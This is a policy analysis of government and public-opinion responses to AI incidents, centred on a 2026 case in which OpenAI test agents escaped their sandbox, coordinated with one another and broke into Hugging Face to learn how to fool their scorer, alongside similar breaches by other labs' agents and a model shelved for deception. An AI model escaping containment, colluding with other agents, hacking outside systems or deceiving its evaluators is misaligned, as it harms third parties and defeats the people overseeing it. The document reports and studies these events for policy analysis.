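The ChatGPT leak fits this explanation worst. The harm was small and undramatic, no victim became well known, and there was nothing to film. Of the four features, only existing legal power clearly predicts a response, and it predicts more responses than occurred. The GDPR applies throughout the EU, so authorities in 27 countries could use the same article against the same company over the same leak, but only Italy's blocked the service. It is rare for both the incident and the law to be identical across countries, and this case suggests that much depends on who holds the legal power.

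The Garante had already acted against other apps before its ChatGPT order. In January 2021, after a ten-year-old girl died in Palermo, it restricted TikTok for failing to check users' ages. In February 2023, less than two months before the ChatGPT order, it blocked the companion chatbot Replika in Italy, partly because of risks to children. It also restricted the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025, and in its annual report the Garante (2026) introduces that decision by noting that the app had gained millions of downloads within days. Given this record, the Garante might well have acted against ChatGPT in 2023 without any leak.

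The other authorities may have been less reluctant than the count of one in 27 suggests. Spain, France, Poland and several German states received complaints or opened investigations that spring, and the national authorities set up a joint task force. OpenAI also offered its new objection form to users across Europe, so French or Spanish officials could get much of the benefit of the Italian order without issuing their own.

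Even so, a forecaster who asks how a typical regulator would react to an incident is asking about the wrong regulator. Suppose each of the 27 authorities has only a 5% chance of blocking a chatbot after a minor leak, and that they decide independently. The chance that at least one of them does so is

$$1-0.95^{27}\approx 0.75$$

Authorities share information and watch one another, so their decisions are not really independent and the true figure is probably lower. But a product sold everywhere is exposed to whichever authority acts first, and one block can be enough to change the product for everyone.

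That exposure has shrunk for OpenAI. Since February 2024 the Irish authority has led on its cross-border cases, and under the GDPR the others can act alone only in urgent circumstances, for up to three months at a time. If one authority with a 5% chance of acting replaced all 27, the probability of a block after the same leak would fall from about 75% to 5%, with no change in the harm or the privacy rules.

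## The Hugging Face incident and what governments did next

Italy blocked ChatGPT ten days after a minor leak. When OpenAI's models broke into another company in July 2026, many more politicians reacted, but by early December no government had publicly ordered OpenAI to change anything. Officials had introduced bills, sent questions and obtained promises. Some of this was a direct response to the break-in, but the rest was already under way or owed as much to other incidents that came to light afterwards.

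### What happened in July

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. It ran the tests in an isolated environment and left out some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. From 8 July, AI agents working on the tests got out onto the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for material that would help them cheat. They obtained credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

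The scale of the incident became clear on 26 August, when three outside researchers published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two were from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They reported that roughly 1,200 agents had found one another on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. In their written reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined it to help the others.

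In July, OpenAI (2026) had said that the models were after the test's answers, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that their main aim was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it into passing them. This makes the incident more worrying, because hundreds of agents working together to deceive the system that checks them is much closer to what people mean by loss of control than copying an answer key, which is a familiar kind of cheating. However, whenever the investigators saw agents reason about falsifying records, the target was the scorer, not a human.

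OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June an alert led staff to the test, and they let it continue. On 5 July they found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They shut it down and fixed the faults they knew about, but they restarted the tests two days later, and agents were on the internet again a day after that. When Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe. It realised only on 20 July that its models were probably responsible.

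The outside investigation also had limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their account. They say they noted any removal that mattered to their conclusions. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) points out that about 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased model that the investigators could not use. The investigators also needed another OpenAI model to read most of the material because there was so much of it, and that model had taken part in the attack. These problems probably weaken the conclusions about motive more than the rough counts of agents and messages.

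### How the story grew

Hugging Face blamed an autonomous system of AI agents in its notice of 16 July, but nobody outside OpenAI knew whose model it was. OpenAI disclosed that the model was its own on 21 July, one day after making the connection. It had little choice, because Hugging Face's investigators had also found traces that pointed to OpenAI.

OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented", and Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) repeated the word that day. OpenAI had reasons to play down the accident, as companies usually do, but it also had a reason to publicize it. The company sells AI for computer security, and an accident that shows how dangerous a model is also shows how capable it is. The same announcement invited security teams to apply for access to OpenAI's models.

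Hugging Face, the victim, was unusually forgiving. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its cooperation and used the incident to argue that no company can solve AI safety in secret. That argument suited Hugging Face, which shares AI models openly. Nobody with a grievance led a campaign against OpenAI, as the people in the Grok images or their families might have done against xAI.

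On 24 July, Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, quoted Helen Toner of Georgetown University urging OpenAI to share far more about the incident so that others could learn from it.

Anthropic then revealed that its Claude models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. In the first week of August, Meta became the third major developer to disclose such a breach, which *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) traced to a contractor's mistake in setting up the test. According to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*, somebody had accidentally given Anthropic's and Meta's models internet access. OpenAI's models had to break out to get it. Despite this difference, politicians and journalists mostly treated the cases as one story.

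The investigation brought the story back into the news five weeks after the first announcement. Wijk and colleagues had described "self-risking experiments", in which agents risked failing their own task to gather information for the others. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) described this as "They sacrificed their own" and called an agent that handed out assignments a "boss". These descriptions are defensible, but they make the agents sound like a criminal gang, and Kasperson and colleagues thought this kind of change in wording could most alter a message's effect. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, also used alarming language. The subtitle of her personal account, Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack "a major warning shot" and adds that it might be the last.

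By contrast, OpenAI's technical report, published that same week, described the incident as an "outlier scenario" that needed a rare combination of circumstances. OpenAI also said that the models could be more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure with the protections in the setup that ChatGPT's customers use. That may well reassure customers, but it is less relevant to the next internal test, where OpenAI may again want to measure a model without those protections.

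More incidents came to light in September. On 7 September the European Commission said it was looking into claims that thousands of OpenAI agents had taken control of a German website in May. By 10 September Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case. A researcher also resigned from Anthropic. *AI industry leaders call for development to slow down* (Ruwitch and Martínez, 2026) cited a high-profile resignation and the string of incidents as background to a change of tone among company leaders. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would welcome safety requirements for developers of the most advanced models. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said the pace of development needed to slow.

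The incidents cannot be the only reason for these statements. According to the Guardian, Anthropic had urged a temporary pause in early June, a month before the attack. Both companies were also seeking investors, and a general slowdown would hurt each of them less than slowing down alone. When OpenAI announced a brief pause in training in August, Anthropic did not respond, and Jackson and Ford criticized it for that.

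### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's own safeguards have the clearest connection to the incident. By 23 July it had shut down all work that used the family of research models mainly responsible, and two days later it stopped training the model and its derivatives. In August it published a plan with four measures, each addressing something that had gone wrong in the preceding months: strengthening the isolation of its research systems, monitoring models' reasoning for signs of trouble, training models to behave better, and centralising its incident response.

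This plan may not have required public pressure. The agents had also broken into OpenAI's own network and gained access to stored passwords and keys. Any company would want to fix that, even if nobody outside knew. Publicity probably had more influence on how much OpenAI disclosed and on its decision to let in outside investigators.

In late September, OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed increased deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

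OpenAI attributed shelving the model to the test results, not the July attack, but the two are hard to separate. On 19 July a different model from the same family as Astra had regained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal services. After that, a model that had trouble staying within its task must have looked more alarming than it would have a year earlier. OpenAI might still have held it back without the Hugging Face incident, since a deceptive model is also a poor product. GPT-6.2 Astra came out about seven weeks later, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), so the shelving delayed OpenAI's next flagship by only weeks.

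### Washington's promises and bills

American officials were worried about AI before July. The Center for AI Safety's May newsletter, *AISN #73*, reported that new models had quickly made AI security more visible in Washington, and that American and Chinese leaders had just discussed AI safety in Beijing. The White House had also asked Anthropic not to expand access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. In June, an executive order set out a mainly voluntary approach to the most powerful models. A summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026), emphasises cooperation with companies and the prosecution of criminals who use AI.

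On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the first bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, in the House of Representatives. They named the incident as an example. The bill would require large developers to be technically able to throttle their models, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. A bipartisan bill usually takes more than two days to draft, so Lieu and Moran had probably done much of the work already and used the incident to draw attention to it, as Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs do.

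The White House's main response came on 29 September, when President Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Despite its name, the accord is about the advanced models that companies are building now. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that Trump had decided to call all AI "super intelligence".

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four commitments:

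1. Companies monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure that the models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the whole arrangement and hears from both sets of checkers.

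Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties or penalties. The signatories left open turning the measures into law later, and Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as making self-regulation Washington's official answer to a series of safety failures.

The clause on hacking is the best evidence that the summer's events affected the accord's content. The June order treated hacking mainly as something criminals and foreign adversaries do with AI, whereas the accord also covers models that hack unprompted. Mascellino connects the clause to disclosures by three of the signatories, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The accord is voluntary, as the administration already preferred, so the incidents seem to have changed what the White House asked companies to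 promise but not its unwillingness to compel them.

Companies have since added some deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that they agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and set dates in January for common standards and board reviews. Outsiders will at least be able to check whether the companies meet these dates, but the auditors' independence will be harder to judge because each company hires its own.

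Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want much stricter rules. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, also from September, would outlaw both AI far more capable than people and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a federal department for AI, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) in the magazine Reason. The bill targets superintelligence in general, and better-isolated test environments would not satisfy its sponsors. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, had already called for a ban before July's incident, in its *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. The incident gave supporters a new example and probably a larger audience.

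Neither bill had become law by early December. Both will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats won both houses in November, and the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the agenda, with hearings and subpoenas (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that strong legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. He has resisted new safety rules and would probably say the accord makes them unnecessary.

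The incident explains only part of this expectation. Candidates campaigned on jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, which are all unrelated to agents escaping from a test. If Congress acts on AI in 2027, it may well begin with those subjects.

### Brussels asks questions

The European Union already had a law, the AI Act, that requires companies building the most powerful models to work out how those models could do harm and to limit the danger. On 2 August, 12 days after OpenAI's announcement, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties. The timing was coincidental, since the EU had set that date two years earlier.

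OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, and both OpenAI and Anthropic handed over documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the first requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

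The summer's incidents likely prompted that question. But Virkkunen also said the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world, without naming OpenAI or Anthropic. A new regulator usually starts by collecting information, so the AI Office would probably have sent some kind of request that autumn anyway. The incidents gave it more specific questions and two obvious companies to start with.

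The AI Act may not apply to the incident. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the inquiry as a test of whether the law covers models that escape while their developers are still testing them. The act exempts research, and some lawyers say this exemption covers testing. Their argument is stronger because most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release. However, a company could arguably breach its duty to assess risks even during internal research. That reading seems more sensible when a test has harmed someone outside the laboratory, though a court might disagree.

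It is similarly unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack. The act's definition of a serious incident mentions death, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to property. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes that the Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches, but the guidance is not binding.

By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open that month or in January, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. Officials and journalists had used the word "investigation" since September, as in *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (The Brussels Times, 2026), but legally no investigation had begun.

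### London proposes an agreement

In a speech on 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, 2026). Britain will use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

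Burnham warned mainly that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, which did not happen at Hugging Face. The proposed rules on disclosure and independent checks fit the summer's incidents better, because OpenAI had decided for itself what to disclose and whom to let in. Holding the G20 presidency also gives any prime minister a reason to seek an international initiative.

Burnham wants international principles before a British AI bill. Members of Parliament had called in September for new legislation and an independent AI regulator, but the International Bar Association describes their report as a response to deepfakes and the misuse of biometric data. Pressure for a domestic law therefore came not only from the Hugging Face incident, and the government has so far delayed legislation.

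### Which of these is binding

| Response, 2026 | Reason given | What else could explain it | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's new safeguards, from July | The Hugging Face incident | Agents had broken into OpenAI's own systems | Company policy |
| AI Kill Switch Act, July | AI may evade human control; incident named | Sponsors had probably prepared it | Bill |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September | Danger of superintelligence | Older campaign for a ban | Bill |
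| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved, September | Poor results in alignment tests | A deceptive model is a poor product | Successor released |
| White House Accord, September | Safety of advanced models, including unintended hacking | Existing preference for voluntary measures | Promise, with some deadlines |
| EU information requests, October | Enforcement of the AI Act | New powers since August | Binding duty to answer |
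| British proposal, November | Human control of AI | G20 presidency | Proposal |

The EU's requests are the only binding item in the table. The Commission can fine a company that ignores one or gives a misleading answer, but the requests only require companies to answer questions about a test environment, not to improve it. By 6 December, 138 days had passed since OpenAI's announcement. American pipeline companies received binding orders 20 days after the Colonial Pipeline attack, and Cruise lost its California permits 22 days after its own accident.

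The difference fits the pattern in earlier AI incidents, where officials acted fast if they already had the power to. California could suspend Cruise's permits because robotaxis need them, but nobody in the United States needs a permit to test a model on their own computers. Prosecutors have few legal options either, since the main American hacking law requires proof that somebody intentionally entered a computer without authorisation, and no human at OpenAI seems to have intended this. State laws that require companies to report serious incidents set the threshold so high that no breakout has clearly reached it, according to Fischer and Presta.

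### One event or several?

OpenAI's safeguards and the AI Kill Switch Act are the easiest responses to attribute to the Hugging Face incident alone. OpenAI was fixing its own failure, and Lieu and Moran acted two days after OpenAI's announcement. The accord is much harder to attribute to the incident alone, because five of its six signatories had no part in the attack.

The later admissions changed what the first one seemed to mean. On 21 July a legislator could believe that OpenAI had been careless, or that the whole industry had a problem. Suppose that these seemed equally likely. If the problem was general, each competitor that checked its own tests might have had a 60% chance of finding something similar, compared with 15% if it was not. Anthropic and Meta both found something, which multiplies the odds of a general problem by four twice:

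$$\left(\frac{0.60}{0.15}\right)^2=16,\qquad \frac{16}{16+1}\approx 0.94$$

The legislator's belief in a general problem rises from 50% to 94%. If another company had checked equally carefully and found nothing, that belief would fall back to about 88%. Nobody outside the industry knows how many companies checked and found nothing, because such companies have little to announce. The figures also depend on treating the cases as similar. Anthropic's and Meta's incidents are good evidence that models will attack outside systems if they can reach them, but weaker evidence that models can escape from a well-built test environment.

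When people believe the problem extends beyond one company, new rules are easier to justify, because an apology or a resignation at that company no longer seems adequate.

But the cluster was partly a result of the first event. The other companies' models had broken into systems independently of OpenAI, but the companies disclosed this only after OpenAI went public, when journalists were asking about such incidents and silence had become riskier. Without the Hugging Face attack, some of these cases might have stayed private or appeared months later as minor security notices. O'Donovan's research suggests that policy windows open when experience of a problem accumulates. Here much of that experience had accumulated privately, and one incident led to its disclosure within a few weeks.

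Most plausibly, the Hugging Face incident set off the sequence, the other admissions made the failure look industry-wide, and the worries of the spring determined which proposals were ready. The accord and the EU's questions probably would not have taken the form they did without both the first incident and the later ones. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act and the British proposal depend least on any particular incident, since their sponsors are mainly concerned with AI more powerful than the models that attacked Hugging Face.

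## What the polls show before and after the incident

Most Americans were wary of AI and wanted more regulation before OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its models had attacked Hugging Face. They were still wary in the autumn. It is hard to tell whether the incident changed their views, because pollsters rarely asked the same question shortly before and after the disclosure. The most useful comparison, from Quinnipiac University, shows no increase in pessimism. Reuters/Ipsos polls show a three-point rise in a month, but that could be chance.

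### How to measure the effect of an event

Pollsters can measure an incident's effect on opinion by asking the same question, word for word, before and after it. Small differences in wording can change the answers more than the incident does. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 57% of voters would ban local data centres if the alternative was data centres with no AI rules, but only 38% would if the alternative included safeguards. A pollster who asked the first version before the incident and the second after it could have reported a 19-point fall in opposition even if nobody had changed their mind.

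How pollsters find respondents also affects the results. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) leaves out opt-in polls, which anyone can sign up to answer. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When the Pew Research Center put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed.

Publication dates can mislead too. On 16 September Pew published a survey in which 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, but it had done the interviews in late June, before the summer's events.

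Even when pollsters repeat a question exactly, any change in the answers also reflects whatever else happened between the polls. Researchers can avoid much of this problem if a survey happens to be under way when news breaks, by comparing people interviewed just before the news with those interviewed just after. However, people who answer a survey at once tend to differ from those who need several reminders, and many of those interviewed after the news breaks may not have heard it yet.

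In an experiment, researchers randomly choose who reads a news story, so any large difference between readers and non-readers probably comes from the story. But the readers have to read it, usually without hearing the company's reply, and they answer questions minutes later. The experiment therefore measures a story's immediate effect on people who pay attention to it. The effect on the public, which is mostly busy with other things, is likely to be smaller and may not last.

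### Opinion before the disclosure

In mid-May, Fox News (2026) polled 1,002 registered voters, and 77% said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. When asked to choose, 80% put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. In June, the AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters, and 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. The institute used opt-in panels, which is a reason for caution, but even the least popular wording of federal oversight had 59% support.

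The best baseline comes from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, because it asked mostly the same people identical questions twice. The center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports that 65% of respondents in the first round said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026) adds a second round of 1,320 adults, interviewed from 16 to 28 June and from 7 to 19 July. The last interviews took place two days before OpenAI's disclosure. Hugging Face had announced a break-in on 16 July, but few respondents can have heard about it, so the whole survey can serve as a baseline.

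Between the two rounds, the share expecting AI to harm the country over the next decade fell from 42% to 39%, and the share saying the government had done too little rose from 65% to 68%. Both changes were small enough to be due to chance. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%, an increase far too large to be due to chance. Opinion about AI can evidently change substantially in four months without a famous accident, at least on a local issue.

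Pessimism had also risen in the year before the incident. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who believed AI did more harm than good grew from 31% in 2025 to 39% in May 2026, almost back to its 2023 level of 40%. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) to 55% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). Comparing a poll from autumn 2026 with one from 2025 would therefore overstate the incident's effect, because most of the change happened before it.

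### The September polls

In September, Quinnipiac repeated its question about daily life. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports that 53% expected more harm than good, two points fewer than in March, while the share expecting more good was unchanged at 34%. The March poll had 1,397 respondents, and the September poll had 1,202, according to the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı (2026). With samples of that size, a true rise of more than about two points in the share expecting more harm is unlikely.

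This is the clearest evidence against a large effect, but the question was not an ideal test. Someone could be horrified that AI agents had attacked another company and still expect such agents to make no difference to their daily life. A question about whether developers can control their models might have shown a change.

Quinnipiac did ask about that kind of danger in September, and 73% said they were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. There is no earlier answer to the same question, so we can't tell whether this concern was new. Even after a summer of news about escaped agents, 52% were more worried about people using AI to do harm, while 33% were more worried about autonomous AI agents.

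CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from 18 September, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and wanted to slow development but not stop it. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) describes an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. AP-NORC did the interviews between 24 and 28 September and published the poll on 8 October. Both polls describe the public mood well, but measuring opinion once can't show what changed it.

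Comparing different polls can suggest a change that did not happen. In June, the AI Policy Institute found that 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. In the AP-NORC poll, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), people under 30 were more concerned than those over 60. This difference is not good evidence that the incident frightened young people, because Annenberg's survey, which ended before the disclosure, had already found that 47% of people under 30 expected AI to be bad for the country, compared with 30% of those over 65.

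Answers to two other repeated questions changed considerably over much longer periods. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who felt angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while concern among conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. If the incident had frightened everyone who heard about it, conservatives should have become more worried too, unless something else had reassured them. Party loyalties probably explain more of the difference than the incident does.

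| Repeated question | Earlier answer | Later answer | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg: AI will be bad for the country | 42%, February–March 2026 | 39%, June–July 2026 | Both before the disclosure |
| Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 31%, 2025 | 39%, May 2026 | Both before |
| Quinnipiac: more harm than good in daily life | 55%, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 | Before and after |
| Rutgers: angry about AI | 19%, late 2024 | 30%, August 2026 | Before and after, but almost two years apart |
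| Reuters/Ipsos: AI is having a negative impact on society | 36%, August 2026 | 39%, September 2026 | Both after |

### Is a rise of three points real?

A September Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults found that 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% a month earlier (Reuters, 2026, *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high*). The result attracted attention because it was the highest since the question was first asked in March.

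Two polls can differ by a few points simply because they reached different people. The standard error measures how much the difference between them would typically vary by chance. The calculation needs both sample sizes. A similar poll in May had 1,271 respondents, according to Ipsos (2026), so it is reasonable to assume about 1,277 for August as well. The standard error is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.36\times 0.64}{1277}+\frac{0.39\times 0.61}{1277}}\approx 0.019$$

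or about 1.9 percentage points. The observed rise is about 1.6 times as large, and researchers usually want a ratio of about two before they rule out chance. If opinion had not changed at all, a difference of at least three points in one direction or the other would still appear about 12% of the time. The polls are consistent with anything from a fall of about one point to a rise of almost seven.

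The true uncertainty is probably greater. The published figures are rounded, so the measured rise could have been anything from just over two points to just under four. Pollsters also weight responses to match the population, which usually makes results less precise. If weighting had as large an effect here as in Annenberg's survey, the standard error would be about 2.5 points. The record high is also weak evidence that opinion changed. If Reuters/Ipsos had asked the question every month from March to September and opinion had never moved, the latest of the seven results would have had a one in seven chance of being the highest.

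Opinion may still have changed. If the true rise was three points, two polls of this size would detect it only about a third of the time. Ipsos would need to interview about 4,100 people in each poll to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A small real increase is more likely than none, especially since YouGov also reported growing concern that month.

The timing is a bigger problem than the sample size. OpenAI disclosed the attack in July, before either poll. Even if the three-point rise between August and September were certain, it would show only that opinion changed after the first news of the incident. The cause might have been the outside investigation of 26 August, the incidents that other companies disclosed, or something unrelated.

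### Why support for regulation could hardly grow

An event can have little visible effect on support for regulation if most people supported regulation already. A year before the incident, Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) found that 68% wanted the government to regulate AI to ensure public safety, and 67% thought AI would have unpredictable consequences that people ultimately could not control.

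Suppose an incident persuades a third of everyone who does not already hold a given view. If 86% already want an off switch, support rises to about 91%. If 36% think AI is having a negative impact, that share rises to 57%. The incident is equally persuasive in both cases, but the first figure rises by 5 points and the second by 21.

Answers have more room to shift when a question requires a trade-off. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters in June to choose between mandatory standards and a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's, only 21% chose the ban. Repeating that question in August would have been more informative than asking about the off switch. In September, Quinnipiac found that 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, but the two figures are not comparable because Quinnipiac offered four options instead of two.

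Broad agreement can also hide changes in how strongly people feel. A voter who vaguely favoured AI regulation in June might be writing to a senator about it in September, yet give the same answer to both polls.

### Worry without priority

How much people care about AI may matter more to politicians than what they think of it. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters that finished on 3 June, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Only about 2% of voters did both, so those who expected extinction were hardly more likely than other voters to put AI in their top two.

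Some of them probably did not mean it. Saying "likely" to a pollster doesn't commit them to anything, and people may treat the question as a way to express general dislike of AI. Others may believe it and think voting won't help. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, more than trusted either one.

The incident therefore had far more room to raise the importance voters place on AI than to raise their support for regulating it. The right test would be to repeat Jain's question about important issues in August and again a few months later. A rise from 6% to 12% would leave AI well behind the economy, but it would double the number of voters a candidate might win over by talking about AI.

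### What people thought when they heard the story

The research firm Engagious happened to test reactions to the incident while it was still news. It held focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women on 28 and 29 July and again on 13 and 20 August. Participants turned a dial to show how they felt as they listened to arguments for AI regulation.

The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as evidence that catastrophe was possible. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, the researchers replaced the warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face attack. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that this had a sizable persuasive effect, and that dangers that had sounded like scaremongering now seemed plausible. Many participants were horrified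 and brought up *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

This is good evidence that the story can work as a warning, but it doesn't measure how strong the effect is. The researchers did not assign people to the two scripts at random. They had also changed other parts of the second script, adding an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction and replacing the claim that AI makes people stupid with the claim that it is dehumanising. Focus groups are small, and each participant heard the story from someone who had written it to persuade them.

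Participants in the first round backed all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The incident made a reason for regulation more convincing to people who mostly wanted regulation already.

Most focus group participants had not heard of the incident before they arrived, three or four weeks after OpenAI's announcement. That may explain why a story that shocked participants barely shows up in national polls. If a third of the public hears about an incident and one in ten of them changes their answer to a poll question, the national result moves by about three points.

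In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed headlines about AI to 10,800 people in three randomised experiments. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. But these headlines were general warnings, and it is an open question whether a report of an actual incident would have a larger effect.

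*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) used real AI incidents to create 24 scenarios about a fictional chatbot and tested them on 960 Americans. Participants readily recognised failures visible in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but were often unaware of problems that start earlier, in how companies develop and release a model. The study did not compare people who had read about an incident with people who had not, but it suggests one reason why news of the July attack was slow to reach the public. The agents escaped from an internal test and broke into another company's systems, and none of this showed up in the answers people get from a chatbot.

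### Other news in September

By the September polls, people had more than the incident to react to. A researcher had left Anthropic over the danger to humanity, company leaders were calling for slower development, and candidates for Congress were arguing about data centres. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the companies' calls for slower development. People tend to overstate how closely they follow the news, but the figure still contrasts strikingly with the focus groups a month before.

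Journalists also connected the polls with the warnings. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) presented its poll results as following statements by industry figures. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* opened by describing a series of warnings that week. Britain had no midterm elections, so the increase in worry there suggests an international cause, such as the warnings or the incidents.

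The summer's incidents were part of the reason for the warnings, so the two were not entirely separate causes. Altman's statement is a competing explanation for a change in opinion if he would have called for safety requirements anyway. If he spoke because of the incident, the effect of his statement is part of the incident's effect. Polls cannot distinguish between these possibilities, but a poll in the last week of July would at least have preceded the September warnings.

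### After Three Mile Island and Fukushima

Nuclear accidents offer some idea of how large a shift in opinion to expect and how long it might last. In 1976 Gallup asked Americans whether nuclear plants were safe enough or should cut back their operations until stricter rules were in place, and 40% wanted them to cut back. In April 1979, days after the Three Mile Island accident, 66% did. By January 1980 the share had fallen to 55%, which means about two-fifths of the increase had disappeared within nine months.

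The accident may not have caused the entire 26-point change, because opposition to nuclear power was already growing in the three years before it. But opposition to building more reactors kept growing into the early 1980s, after the initial shock had faded. Allan Mazur, a sociologist who studied news coverage of the accident, found that opposition tended to rise and fall with the amount of coverage.

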